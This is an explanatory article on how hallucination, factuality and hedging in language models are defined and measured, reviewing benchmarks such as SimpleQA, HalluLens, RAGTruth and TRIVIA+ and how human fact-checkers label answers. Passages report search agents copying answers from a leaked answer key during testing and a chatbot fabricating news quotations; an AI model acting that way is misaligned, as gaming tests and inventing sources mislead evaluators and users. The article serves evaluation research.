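# Measuring hallucination, factuality and appropriate hedging in language model outputs with human-annotated evaluation sets

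## What is being measured when a model's answers are checked for hallucination and hedging?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in their training data. Their prose is about equally fluent whether the content is true, false or made up, so readers often can't tell from the wording that something is wrong. Researchers call content a hallucination when a model presents it as fact but it is false, invented or unsupported by the source the model was supposed to use.

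To find out how often this happens, researchers build an evaluation set, a fixed collection of prompts, sometimes with model responses attached. They run a model on the prompts and have people, or a second language model acting as an automatic judge, label the answers. The result is usually a percentage, and its meaning depends on what the labellers were looking for. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how different the faults can be.

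Someone asks a model who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and it answers Haruki Murakami. This is a factual error, because Jon Fosse won. The model was working closed-book, which means it answered from what it learned in training, without documents or search.

Another user pastes in a news article and asks for a summary. According to the article, a company called TechCorp took in $2.1 billion in a quarter, but analysts had expected $2.3 billion. According to the summary, TechCorp exceeded expectations. Anyone can catch this error using the article alone.

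A third user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country that exists only in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, although it has a document explaining that Freedonia is fictional. A good response would have pointed out that the question has no answer.

### Truth, support and commitment

The Nobel answer fails on factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world. The TechCorp summary fails on faithfulness to a source, which is agreement with a text the model was given, whether or not that text is true. The two can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but departs from the passage, so a researcher who works on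 summaries might call it a hallucination, while one who works on open-ended questions might not.

A newer model can also score higher on one of the two properties and lower on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google suite with separate tests for closed-book questions and for answers that must stay within a given document. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the closed-book questions correctly, against 63.2% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored lower on the document test, with 69.0% against 74.2%.

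Attribution is the property that a statement is supported by an identified source. It is close to faithfulness, but it concerns the link between one statement and one source, whether or not the source is right. For example, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature might correctly name Jon Fosse but cite a page about the 2022 prize, which doesn't support the answer. If it names Haruki Murakami and cites a blog that names him as the winner, the attribution holds but the answer is false.

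Abstention and hedging concern how far the model commits to an answer. An abstention gives no answer, such as "I don't know". A hedge is wording that expresses less commitment to a claim while still making it, such as "I think it was Fosse" or "probably Fosse". A hedged claim can still be right or wrong, but an abstention needs a different kind of scoring because it contains no claim to check.

Published work often blurs that last distinction. The "hedging rate" in the FACTS suite is the percentage of questions a model did not attempt, which is abstention. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put refusals and low-confidence answers ("I am not sure but maybe ...") into a single category, expressed uncertainty. Two papers' figures for hedging can therefore measure different behaviours.

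### Why definitions of hallucination conflict

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" in several senses. Liu and colleagues trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the input document does not support, even if the passage is true. They came to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source. When models began answering questions without a source document, many authors stretched "source" to cover world knowledge, and hallucination came to mean something like fluent falsehood.

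Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to that broader usage in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination but redefine both. An intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input context. An extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. Neither definition depends on whether the output is true. They treat factuality as a separate problem, which requires an authority outside the model to settle what is true.

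Their examples, written in December 2024, all concern the Summer Olympics:

- A model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent host. The answer is out of date, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it matches the training data. By the HalluLens definition this is a factual error and no hallucination.
- A model names Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games. Nothing in the training data supports this, so it is an extrinsic hallucination.
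- A user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. This is true and an intrinsic hallucination.

Bang and colleagues draw the line here because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces invention but adds no knowledge, which the model can get from a search engine instead.

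Outsiders rarely get to see a model's training data, so HalluLens assumes that nearly every advanced model was trained on Wikipedia and generates questions from its pages. To test things absent from the training data, it invents names, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse or an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and treats any description of them as a hallucination. A wrong answer to one of the Wikipedia questions would also count as an error in an ordinary factuality test, so in practice the two kinds of test overlap more than their definitions suggest. They differ when the training data is outdated or wrong. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that faithfully repeats a popular myth passes. This may suit an engineer looking for what to repair, but it is little help to a reader deciding whether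 to believe the answer.

Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error. By this definition, a model that signals doubt has not hallucinated, because it has warned the reader. The team audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In their small survey of 24 first authors, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

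They put closed-book questions to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in many phrasings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 2% of the wrongly answered questions were classed as expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to admit ignorance, the share rose to 32%. However, a question counts as uncertain if the model never answers it correctly and expresses doubt under at least one of the tested conditions, even if its answer to the original prompt was firm and false. The increase therefore shows that these models will often admit ignorance when invited to, but not that their original answers expressed any doubt.

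Liu and colleagues try to settle the disagreement by requiring the designer of each evaluation to name a reference world, which may be a document, a database or the real world. The designer also states which part of it the model could see and which source takes precedence when two disagree. The evaluator then splits the response into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The response counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false in the reference world. This approach can handle both the TechCorp summary and the Nobel answer, but it leaves two issues unresolved.

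The first gap is invented detail that nobody can refute. The Freedonia response also gave the country a population of two million. Liu and colleagues mark that claim "unknown", so it would not by itself make the response a hallucination. HalluLens would count it as one, as it does any detail about something that does not exist. The second gap is hedging. The framework does not cover a claim of the form "X is likely true" unless the model attaches something testable, such as a probability of 70%. Most everyday hedges include no number, so the framework cannot be used to assess them.

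Evaluators can agree on what counts as a wrong answer and still define "hallucination rate" differently. HalluLens divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions a model attempted. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91% by that measure, as Vice reported in *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest*, although it also had the highest knowledge accuracy of any model the firm had tested.

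### An early evaluation of all three: Gemini in 2023

The Gemini Team's technical report *Gemini* (2023), which introduced Google's first Gemini models, includes one of the few evaluations that measured closed-book errors, support by a source and behaviour on unanswerable questions side by side. The models are obsolete and their scores are only of historical interest, but the evaluation's design and its gaps show clearly what such a test involves.

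The closed-book set contained fact-seeking prompts that supplied no source. They ranged from plain questions ("Who is the prime minister of India?") to partly creative tasks, such as writing a 500-word speech in favour of renewable energy. Human annotators fact-checked each response, and Google reported the percentage they found inaccurate.

Prompts in the attribution set required the model to base its response only on a given text. Google's examples include summarising a document, answering a question with cited snippets, answering from a book, and turning part of a meeting transcript into an email. Annotators checked each response against the sources in its prompt, using a published standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

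The hedging set contained prompts with no good answer, either because they rested on a false premise or because they asked for information that the accompanying text did not contain. The model was supposed to acknowledge that it could not answer, so what Google called hedging was mostly abstention. Google used "an automatic evaluation setup", not human raters, to measure whether models "hedge accurately", and did not describe the setup further.

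Google used the sets to test two versions of Gemini API Pro, its mid-sized model as offered to developers. Only one version had additional training aimed at these three behaviours. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Closed-book: inaccurate responses | Attribution: AIS score | Hedging: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without factuality-focused training | 6.7% [5.8, 7.8] | 40.2% [37.9, 42.5] | 0% |
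| After the final stage of training | 3.8% [3.1, 4.8] | 60.0% [57.6, 62.1] | 69.3% |
| Who or what judged | Human annotators | Human annotators | Automatic procedure |

Google did not state how many responses the annotators rated, but we can estimate the number of ratings from the published 95% intervals. If a percentage p comes from n independent ratings, its interval extends about h = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side, so n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h². For the first closed-book figure, p is 0.067 and h is about 0.010, which makes n roughly 2,400. The same calculation gives about 1,900 for the second closed-book figure and about 1,750 and 1,800 for the two attribution figures. We therefore estimate that each human figure is based on around 2,000 ratings, though rounding in the published intervals could shift each estimate by a few hundred. If several annotators rated the same response, there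 were fewer distinct prompts than ratings.

The report describes relative changes when it says that the inaccuracy rate "is halved" and attribution accuracy "is increased by 50%". Inaccurate responses fell by 2.9 percentage points, or 43% of the starting rate, so "halved" slightly overstates the drop. If the two samples are treated as independent, sampling error alone allows a true reduction of between about a quarter and somewhat more than half. Attribution rose by 19.8 points, or 49% of the starting score. A reader who took "50%" to mean percentage points would expect a final score of about 90% instead of 60%. An earlier version of the report also used "halved", but for a 57% fall in the closed-book rate, from 7.9% to 3.4%.

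The report leaves out much of what a reader would need to interpret the scores:

- **The prompts.** An inaccuracy rate of 6.7% could reflect a careful model or easy questions. In HalluLens, GPT-4o, a later model from OpenAI, got 45% of the Wikipedia questions it attempted wrong. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of that contrast.
- **The annotators' instructions.** Google counted inaccurate responses, but does one wrong date spoil a 500-word speech? If so, long answers had many more chances to fail than short ones.
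- **Inter-annotator agreement**, meaning how often independent annotators give the same label, usually corrected for chance. When only a few responses in a hundred are inaccurate, a few mistaken labels in a hundred would be as large as the improvement Google reported. The confidence intervals cover sampling error and leave this kind of error out.
- **The hedging judge.** The procedure could have been a search for set phrases or a language model with a detailed rubric. Google gave no check of it against human labels, no size for the set and no confidence interval.

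The starting hedging score of exactly 0% is somewhat suspicious because it implies that the model without the extra training never identified a false premise or a missing fact. Google may have selected prompts on which that model had already failed, or the automatic procedure may have recognised only the style of reply that the training taught. The report does not give enough information to tell. The test also could not have detected whether a model had learned to decline too often, since every prompt in the set was unanswerable.

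The table supports the narrower claim that the training moved all three measures in the intended direction. For the two human-rated measures, the change is too large for sampling error to explain. The Gemini Team had curated training examples for these same three behaviours, so the test shows that the training worked on the behaviours it targeted.

By December 2025, Google had changed the role of its human annotators. In the closed-book part of the FACTS suite, three annotators verify each question and its reference answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then grades the models' responses. The meaning of a hedging score also changed. Every question in this set has one verified answer, so declining to respond never counts towards accuracy, whereas declining was the desired response on the 2023 hedging set. Gemini 3 Pro's hedging rate of 1.4% on the newer test therefore does not indicate a decline from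 the 69.3% recorded in 2023.

Public reports of hallucination rates can still omit the definition of a hallucination. In November 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google's new Gemini 4 Neon had the lowest hallucination rate yet in internal tests on Antigravity, the company's coding platform. The article does not explain what counted as a hallucination in those tests.

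## How are the evaluation sets built?

Researchers build three kinds of evaluation set for hallucination. They differ in what the builder prepares in advance and what someone has to check later.

- **Questions with reference answers.** The builder writes short questions and records the correct answer to each. Anyone can then run a new model on the questions and compare its answers with the key, usually with an automatic judge. People write most such questions, though Artificial Analysis has a language model write those in its AA-Omniscience test.
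- **Open prompts.** The builder writes requests that call for a longer response and supplies no key, so people or a judge must fact-check whatever each model writes. Google's 2023 closed-book set worked this way, as does LongFact, a set of open-ended prompts from 2024.
- **Labelled responses.** The builder collects responses that already exist and has people mark the errors in them. Because the responses never change, such a set can't measure a new model. It is mainly useful for testing judges: a researcher has a judge label the same responses and counts how often it agrees with the people.

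An answer key is easy to reuse, but it limits the test to questions with one short answer. A model that does well on those may still write inaccurate long answers. Open prompts test long answers directly, but they require new fact-checking for every model.

### SimpleQA and its answer key

The best-known set with an answer key is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built at OpenAI. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to write them, under five rules:

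- The question has a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. A trainer had to ask "which city" or "which company".
- The answer does not change over time. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* has to name the season.
- A web page supports the answer, and the trainer supplies the link.
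- Someone could have answered the question by the end of 2023.
- The question is hard for current models. The trainer looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one of them was wrong.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped a question if the two answers differed, or if the second trainer thought the question had several answers or an answer that could change. The trainers' sources also had to come from at least two websites.

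To estimate how many errors remained, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, and the team read all 56. The grader had wrongly rejected 15. In another 13, the third trainer had answered incompletely or misread the source. The other 28 revealed a problem with the question or its reference answer. One question asked for the year in which an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which happened in both 2014 and 2015.

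Wei and colleagues therefore put the error rate at around 3%. But the check could only find errors where the third trainer disagreed with the answer key. It would have missed an error if all three trainers relied on the same mistaken page. This could have happened with Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google reworked SimpleQA because its answer key contained errors, its questions were repetitive and its range of subjects was narrow. At each step they recorded how many questions remained and how Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on them. The score combines the percentage of all questions answered correctly with the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so its score is close to a plain percentage correct.

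| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' restrictions | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
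| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keep the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Many questions in SimpleQA came from the same web pages, so Google kept one question per page. When a page had several, Google preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly.

SimpleQA had 119 near-duplicate questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, 2.7% of the set. A model that knew those dates would have gained almost three points. Haas and colleagues suspect that individual trainers wrote such groups of similar questions because of how OpenAI rewarded the work, but OpenAI did not publish which trainer wrote each question. Google looked for duplicates first by comparing numerical representations of each question's meaning, then by comparing the words. The second pass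 found eight questions about Indian vehicle registration codes and seven about episodes of *South Park*.

**Publishers' restrictions.** Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to train on their pages. Google removed every question whose source pages gave this instruction to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, whether or not the answer was right. This removed 809 questions, 30% of those still in the set. It makes the comparison between models fairer, because the facts in SimpleQA are often so obscure that only a few sites mention them, and a developer that respected the restrictions could lose points for doing so.

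**Balance.** About a third of SimpleQA's answers were dates, which penalised models that were particularly weak on dates. Google removed questions from the largest categories, again keeping those that were hardest for the three models. Dates make up 22% of the finished set, according to the *SimpleQA Verified* page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently.

Google used the original links and models with web search to find questions on which sources disagreed. It corrected some answers and dropped the questions it could not settle. For numeric answers, it dropped questions whose sources differed by more than 5% from the recorded figure.

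The last two steps removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, which is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. Google may have applied a stricter standard, but the earlier steps probably also contributed, because selecting questions that good models fail tends to keep those with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

**Numeric ranges.** The original grading instructions required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. Google instead added an accepted range to the answer key. For example, the recorded number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts, up to about 50, must match exactly. Medium-sized quantities have a margin of about 1%, and quantities above 10,000 have a margin of about 5%. This step removed no questions but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by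 1.9 points.

The cleaning had made the set easier, and Google wanted to leave room for future models to improve, so it discarded 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score then fell from 58.4% to 55.6%, and removing those questions explains almost all of the drop. A score of 58.4% on 1,073 questions means about 627 correct answers. If the model had answered all 73 discarded questions correctly, it would keep 554 out of 1,000, or 55.4%.

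An answer key is harder to verify when each answer is a list, because one wrong or missing item makes the whole answer wrong. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) built the 9,045 questions in *ListQA* at Amazon. Each answer has three to ten items, all drawn from Wikipedia tables. A second annotator checked every question and answer. Of the submissions, 39% passed unchanged, 51% needed minor corrections, and the team discarded the other 10%.

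The team then audited 481 of the finished questions against their source tables and found errors in eight, or 1.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 3.2%, which implies about 70 to 290 faulty questions in the full set. Most of the eight had ambiguous wording, not false facts. The auditors used the same Wikipedia tables as the annotators, so they could not have caught mistakes in Wikipedia itself.

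### What choosing hard questions does to a score

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified both use adversarial selection, keeping questions that existing models get wrong. This makes it easier to tell strong models apart. Older sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy for that. If every model scores about 98%, the differences between them are hard to separate from chance.

When builders select questions because a model gets them wrong, the score no longer estimates how often users meet errors. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of the factual questions that people ask it, so it fails 200 out of 10,000. If a builder keeps those 200 and adds 100 that the model gets right, the model scores 33% on the resulting set. If the builder adds 300 instead, it scores 60%, although the model and its users are the same. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA's questions incorrectly in 2024.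 We can use that figure to compare it with other models on obscure facts, but we can infer very little from it about errors in ordinary use.

Adversarial selection can also distort the ranking, since a model is at a disadvantage on questions chosen because it failed them. OpenAI selected the SimpleQA questions against its own models, so it checked Anthropic's Claude models too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all the questions right, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. These low scores suggest that SimpleQA was hard for models in general, not only for the ones used to build it.

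The results for SimpleQA Verified are less reassuring. GPT-4o, one of the three models Google used to select questions, scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another of the three, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. These were the only statistically significant drops among 13 models. The pattern is not uniform, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half a point higher even though Google had also selected against an earlier Gemini model. Still, comparing GPT-4o with a newer model on this set probably overstates the progress made since GPT-4o.

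The instructions given to models can change even when the questions stay the same. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to treat SimpleQA Verified as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, and it retired the scores it had measured without that instruction.

### Labelled responses: inserted errors and natural ones

To test a judge, researchers need reliably labeled responses, some with errors and some without. The easiest way to get errors is to introduce them deliberately. HaluEval, a widely used set from 2023, contains answers that ChatGPT was told to make plausible but false.

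*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled version of this method. It starts with correct answers to questions and human-written summaries of dialogues, in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. A language model then edits each text to introduce exactly one error of a chosen type, such as a swapped name, a changed relation (for example, the order of two events) or an invented statement. Two native speakers of each language compare the original with the edited version and label what they find, without knowing which type of error the model was supposed to insert.

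With this method the builder knows where each error is and can balance the error types, which would be difficult with errors that models make unprompted. But in Turkish and Hindi, attempts to change a relation often produced ungrammatical sentences, which the annotators rejected, so those languages have fewer errors of that type. The task is also easier than most real checking, because the judge receives the correct text next to the altered one and only has to classify the difference.

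A more serious concern is that inserted errors may be easy to recognise as insertions. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, using two models as judges. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written prompt and no special training, and they trained Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, separately on labelled examples from each set.

- On HaluEval's inserted errors, the prompted judge was right 81.5% of the time and the trained judge 99.6%.
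- On RAGTruth, a set of natural errors, the figures were 80.6% and 87.4%.
- On the team's own set of natural errors, TRIVIA+, they were 74.9% and 72.7%.

Training made the small model almost perfect at detecting inserted errors but gave it no advantage on TRIVIA+, probably because it learned to spot traces of the insertion. Its accuracy on TRIVIA+ was 72.7%, but a judge that approved every response would score about 65%, because about 35% of the responses contain a hallucination.

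Natural errors take more work to collect, because people have to find them. RAGTruth (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the natural sets described here, with 17,790 responses. Six models from 2023 each completed the same 2,965 tasks: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a business from its Yelp data, and summarising news. Two annotators independently marked the words in each response that contradicted the source or went beyond it. Responses where their markings differed considerably received a third review.

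Annotators found at least one hallucination in 43% of the responses, but the rate was 69% for the business descriptions and around 30% for the other tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The hallucinations include statements that may be true but that the source does not mention, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues tag these statements so that other researchers can leave them out.

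Even careful annotators miss errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that when annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth responses, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865, or from about one for every five responses to about two per response. A stricter standard could account for some of the increase. But if most of the new markings are right, any judge that correctly detected these errors was charged with false alarms under the original labels.

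TRIVIA+ was an attempt to do better. Chen and colleagues, at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, began with seven criteria for a good set:

1. The errors arise naturally.
2. People verify the labels used for testing.
3. The source texts are long.
4. The training labels include realistic mistakes, so that researchers can study how judges cope with them.
5. The responses include both statements that contradict the source and statements that it cannot confirm.
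6. Several models wrote the responses.
7. The material covers several domains.

None of the 23 earlier evaluation sets reviewed for TRIVIA+ met all seven criteria. The source texts in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000, compared with an average of 1,300 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

Long texts were difficult to label. After two rounds of training, the 18 annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the team relied on repeated labels. Two annotators labelled each sentence in the first third of the data. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did, up to a maximum of six.

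The team then used the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method that estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with the others, and removed several weak annotators. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each of the other samples. A response takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole response unfaithful.

TRIVIA+ also favoured difficult cases. Most answers from a good model are fine, so paying people to read them yields few errors. TRIVIA+ therefore put the questions to the largest of its three models and kept those where the answer shared almost no words with the reference answer. This filter raises the proportion of errors without altering any response, so the 35% hallucination rate is partly a result of the filter. It could also leave out subtle errors, such as an answer that repeats the reference with one wrong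 digit. TRIVIA+ found that judges performed about equally well at different levels of word overlap, but it tested only the low range it had kept.

To build FaithBench, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), mostly at the company Vectara, ran five automatic hallucination detectors on summaries by ten models. They prioritized passages whose summaries the detectors disagreed about, reasoning that people's time is wasted on errors a machine can already find. After removing passages with garbled text, they had 660 summaries of 66 passages.

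Their annotators could use two labels for borderline cases. A "benign" hallucination is absent from the passage but supported by common knowledge or logic, so a reader might welcome it. A "questionable" one is a case on which reasonable people disagree. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 39% counting only clearly unwanted errors and 66% counting all three kinds.

Bao and colleagues warn that their rates and rankings hold only for these hard summaries. The same limit applies to the judges' scores, most of which were little better than guessing. Selecting summaries on which five detectors disagreed lowered the detectors' scores, because at least one must be wrong whenever they split on a yes-or-no question. FaithBench is useful for finding where judges fail, but it greatly understates how often they are right in ordinary use.

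All these sets use prompts that researchers chose. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead draws on a public collection of a million real conversations, recorded between April and August 2023. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of 800 exchanges (31.4%), and in 60% of the exchanges about mathematics.

This comes closer to what users met in 2023 than any figure from a set of hard questions, but it is still not a general error rate:

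- Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, left out topics dominated by stories and computer code, and picked the conversations most typical of each remaining topic.
- Their definition is broad. When a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead, they counted the reply as a hallucination because it did not match the request.
- Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations, but a single annotator labelled the other 200.

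### Leaked and outdated answers

Builders usually publish their evaluation sets so that others can use them, and the answers can then end up in a model's training data. The questions in a test of factual knowledge are a sample from a much larger body of facts. A model trained on the answers knows the sampled facts, but its score no longer measures how much it knows of the rest. Epoch AI suspects that answers from SimpleQA Verified ended up in the training data of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

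A model with web search can also find the answer key during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) logged the pages that three search agents from the company Perplexity retrieved. The agents came across a copy of SimpleQA on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, for about 1% of its questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, the figure was about 3%. In some cases an agent replaced its own answer with the one in the key.

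At that rate, leaks from Hugging Face could have raised a SimpleQA score by little more than one point. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Their method could not count copies elsewhere, such as those in papers and blogs, so the full effect may be larger. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

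Answers also go out of date. SelfAware, a set from 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly says India is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) picked out the questions with changeable answers in five older sets and looked up the current answers online. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of those questions had an outdated reference answer. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of them.

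These percentages apply only to questions whose answers can change, not to whole sets. They may also be somewhat too high because the automatic lookup made mistakes. In a manual check, about one in ten retrieved answers did not match the evidence.

Builders now try to write questions whose answers won't go out of date. OpenAI asked for facts that stay the same and did not let trainers simply add "as of 2023". Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran restricted questions to a specific period, so that "What are the Flying Star Cafe locations?" becomes "Which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024?"

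Neither method helps with labelled responses when the labels stay valid but the models that wrote the responses fall out of use. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) raises this problem for sets built from summaries by models older than ChatGPT, since newer models may make subtler errors. The same problem now applies to RAGTruth and the set of authentic conversations, both built from the output of 2023 models, so doing well on them shows that a judge can find the mistakes of models that few people still use.

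## How do people fact-check a model's answers, and how reliable are they?

Most evaluation sets depend on human labels at some point, and researchers treat those labels as the truth when they score models and automatic judges. But fact-checking involves many small decisions, and careful people can disagree on them.

### Checking one answer by hand

In May 2025, the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search assistant, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. According to the reply, drivers' pay could fall from around £40,000 to £32,000, and the union called this an "assault on wages and working conditions". Under the heading "Key Quotes", the reply listed one quotation from Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the union Unite, and one from a council spokesperson. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union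 (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, in which journalists rated chatbots' answers about the news.

A checker first has to decide how much text to judge at a time. The EBU's journalists rated each whole response on several criteria, which is quick but doesn't show whether one quotation is wrong or all of them are. Labelling each sentence gives more detail. Marking the exact span of words at fault gives even more, but annotators then have to agree on where an error starts and ends. For long answers, some researchers divide sentences into atomic claims that each state one fact, as FActScore did in 2023.

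The error rate for the same text also depends on the unit being judged, such as a sentence or a whole response. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, a ten-sentence response has a 40% chance of containing at least one.

Next, the checker decides what needs checking. The pay figures need it, but the heading "Key Quotes" doesn't because it contains no claim. "Assault on wages" is an opinion, so it can't be fact-checked, but a checker can verify that the union used those words. Checkers also need a rule for incidental details. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict one from HalluTruthQA, a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers. Its annotators labelled a response as hallucinated if any date, quotation or citation in it was wrong, even if the main answer was right.

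Fact-checkers usually start with the sources that the response cites. The BBC article quoted Graham as saying that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but in Perplexity's version they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The other two quotations were not in the cited articles, and the BBC couldn't find them anywhere else, so it concluded that they appeared to be made up. A search can't quite prove this, because the spokesperson might have said those words somewhere that no search engine covers.

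Checkers also need to know when the model answered. The EBU told its journalists to judge each response by the facts on the day the chatbot wrote it and to ignore later developments. Chatbots that named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025 were wrong because he had died in April.

The checker then assigns a label, which can depend on the question asked. Graham's quotation has roughly the right meaning but the wrong words. A checker asked whether the reply is accurate might accept it, but one asked whether the quotations match their sources would have to reject it. The EBU asked its journalists both questions.

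When annotators disagree, a team can take a majority vote, add more annotators or refer the case to an expert. HalluTruthQA's two research assistants sent disputed cases to a specialist in the subject. In the EBU study, a team at each broadcaster reviewed every problem that a journalist had rated as significant and consulted the journalist where necessary. This kind of review removes unjustified complaints but is much less likely to find errors that the journalist missed.

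### Labels between true and false

Annotators who can only choose "true" or "false" have no good label for a claim that nobody can confirm, or for one on which reliable sources disagree. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Google DeepMind gave its raters more options. They could label a sentence "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Doesn't require attribution", or choose "Can't confidently assess".

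The team reduced these labels to two before analysing them. "Unsupported", "Disputed" and "Doesn't require attribution" all became "Inaccurate", while "Can't confidently assess" always counted as a rater error. This made the ratings comparable with the two-valued reference labels, but it merged quite different judgements. A rater who finds no evidence for a claim hasn't shown that it is false, and one who thinks a sentence needs no source may well believe it. Raters also got no credit for admitting doubt, just as models get none on tests that reward only correct answers.

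A model's measured error rate can depend more on how researchers treat unverifiable claims than on how many claims are false. Suppose annotators check 100 claims and find 85 true, 5 false and 10 that they can't verify. The error rate is 5% if unverifiable claims count as acceptable, 5.6% if researchers leave them out, and 15% if they count as errors. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

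How a response presents disputed claims also matters. One of the EBU's questions was "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" A checker can assess whether the answer attributes each view to the people who hold it, but can't mark it simply true or false. The EBU therefore had journalists rate separately whether each response distinguished opinion from fact.

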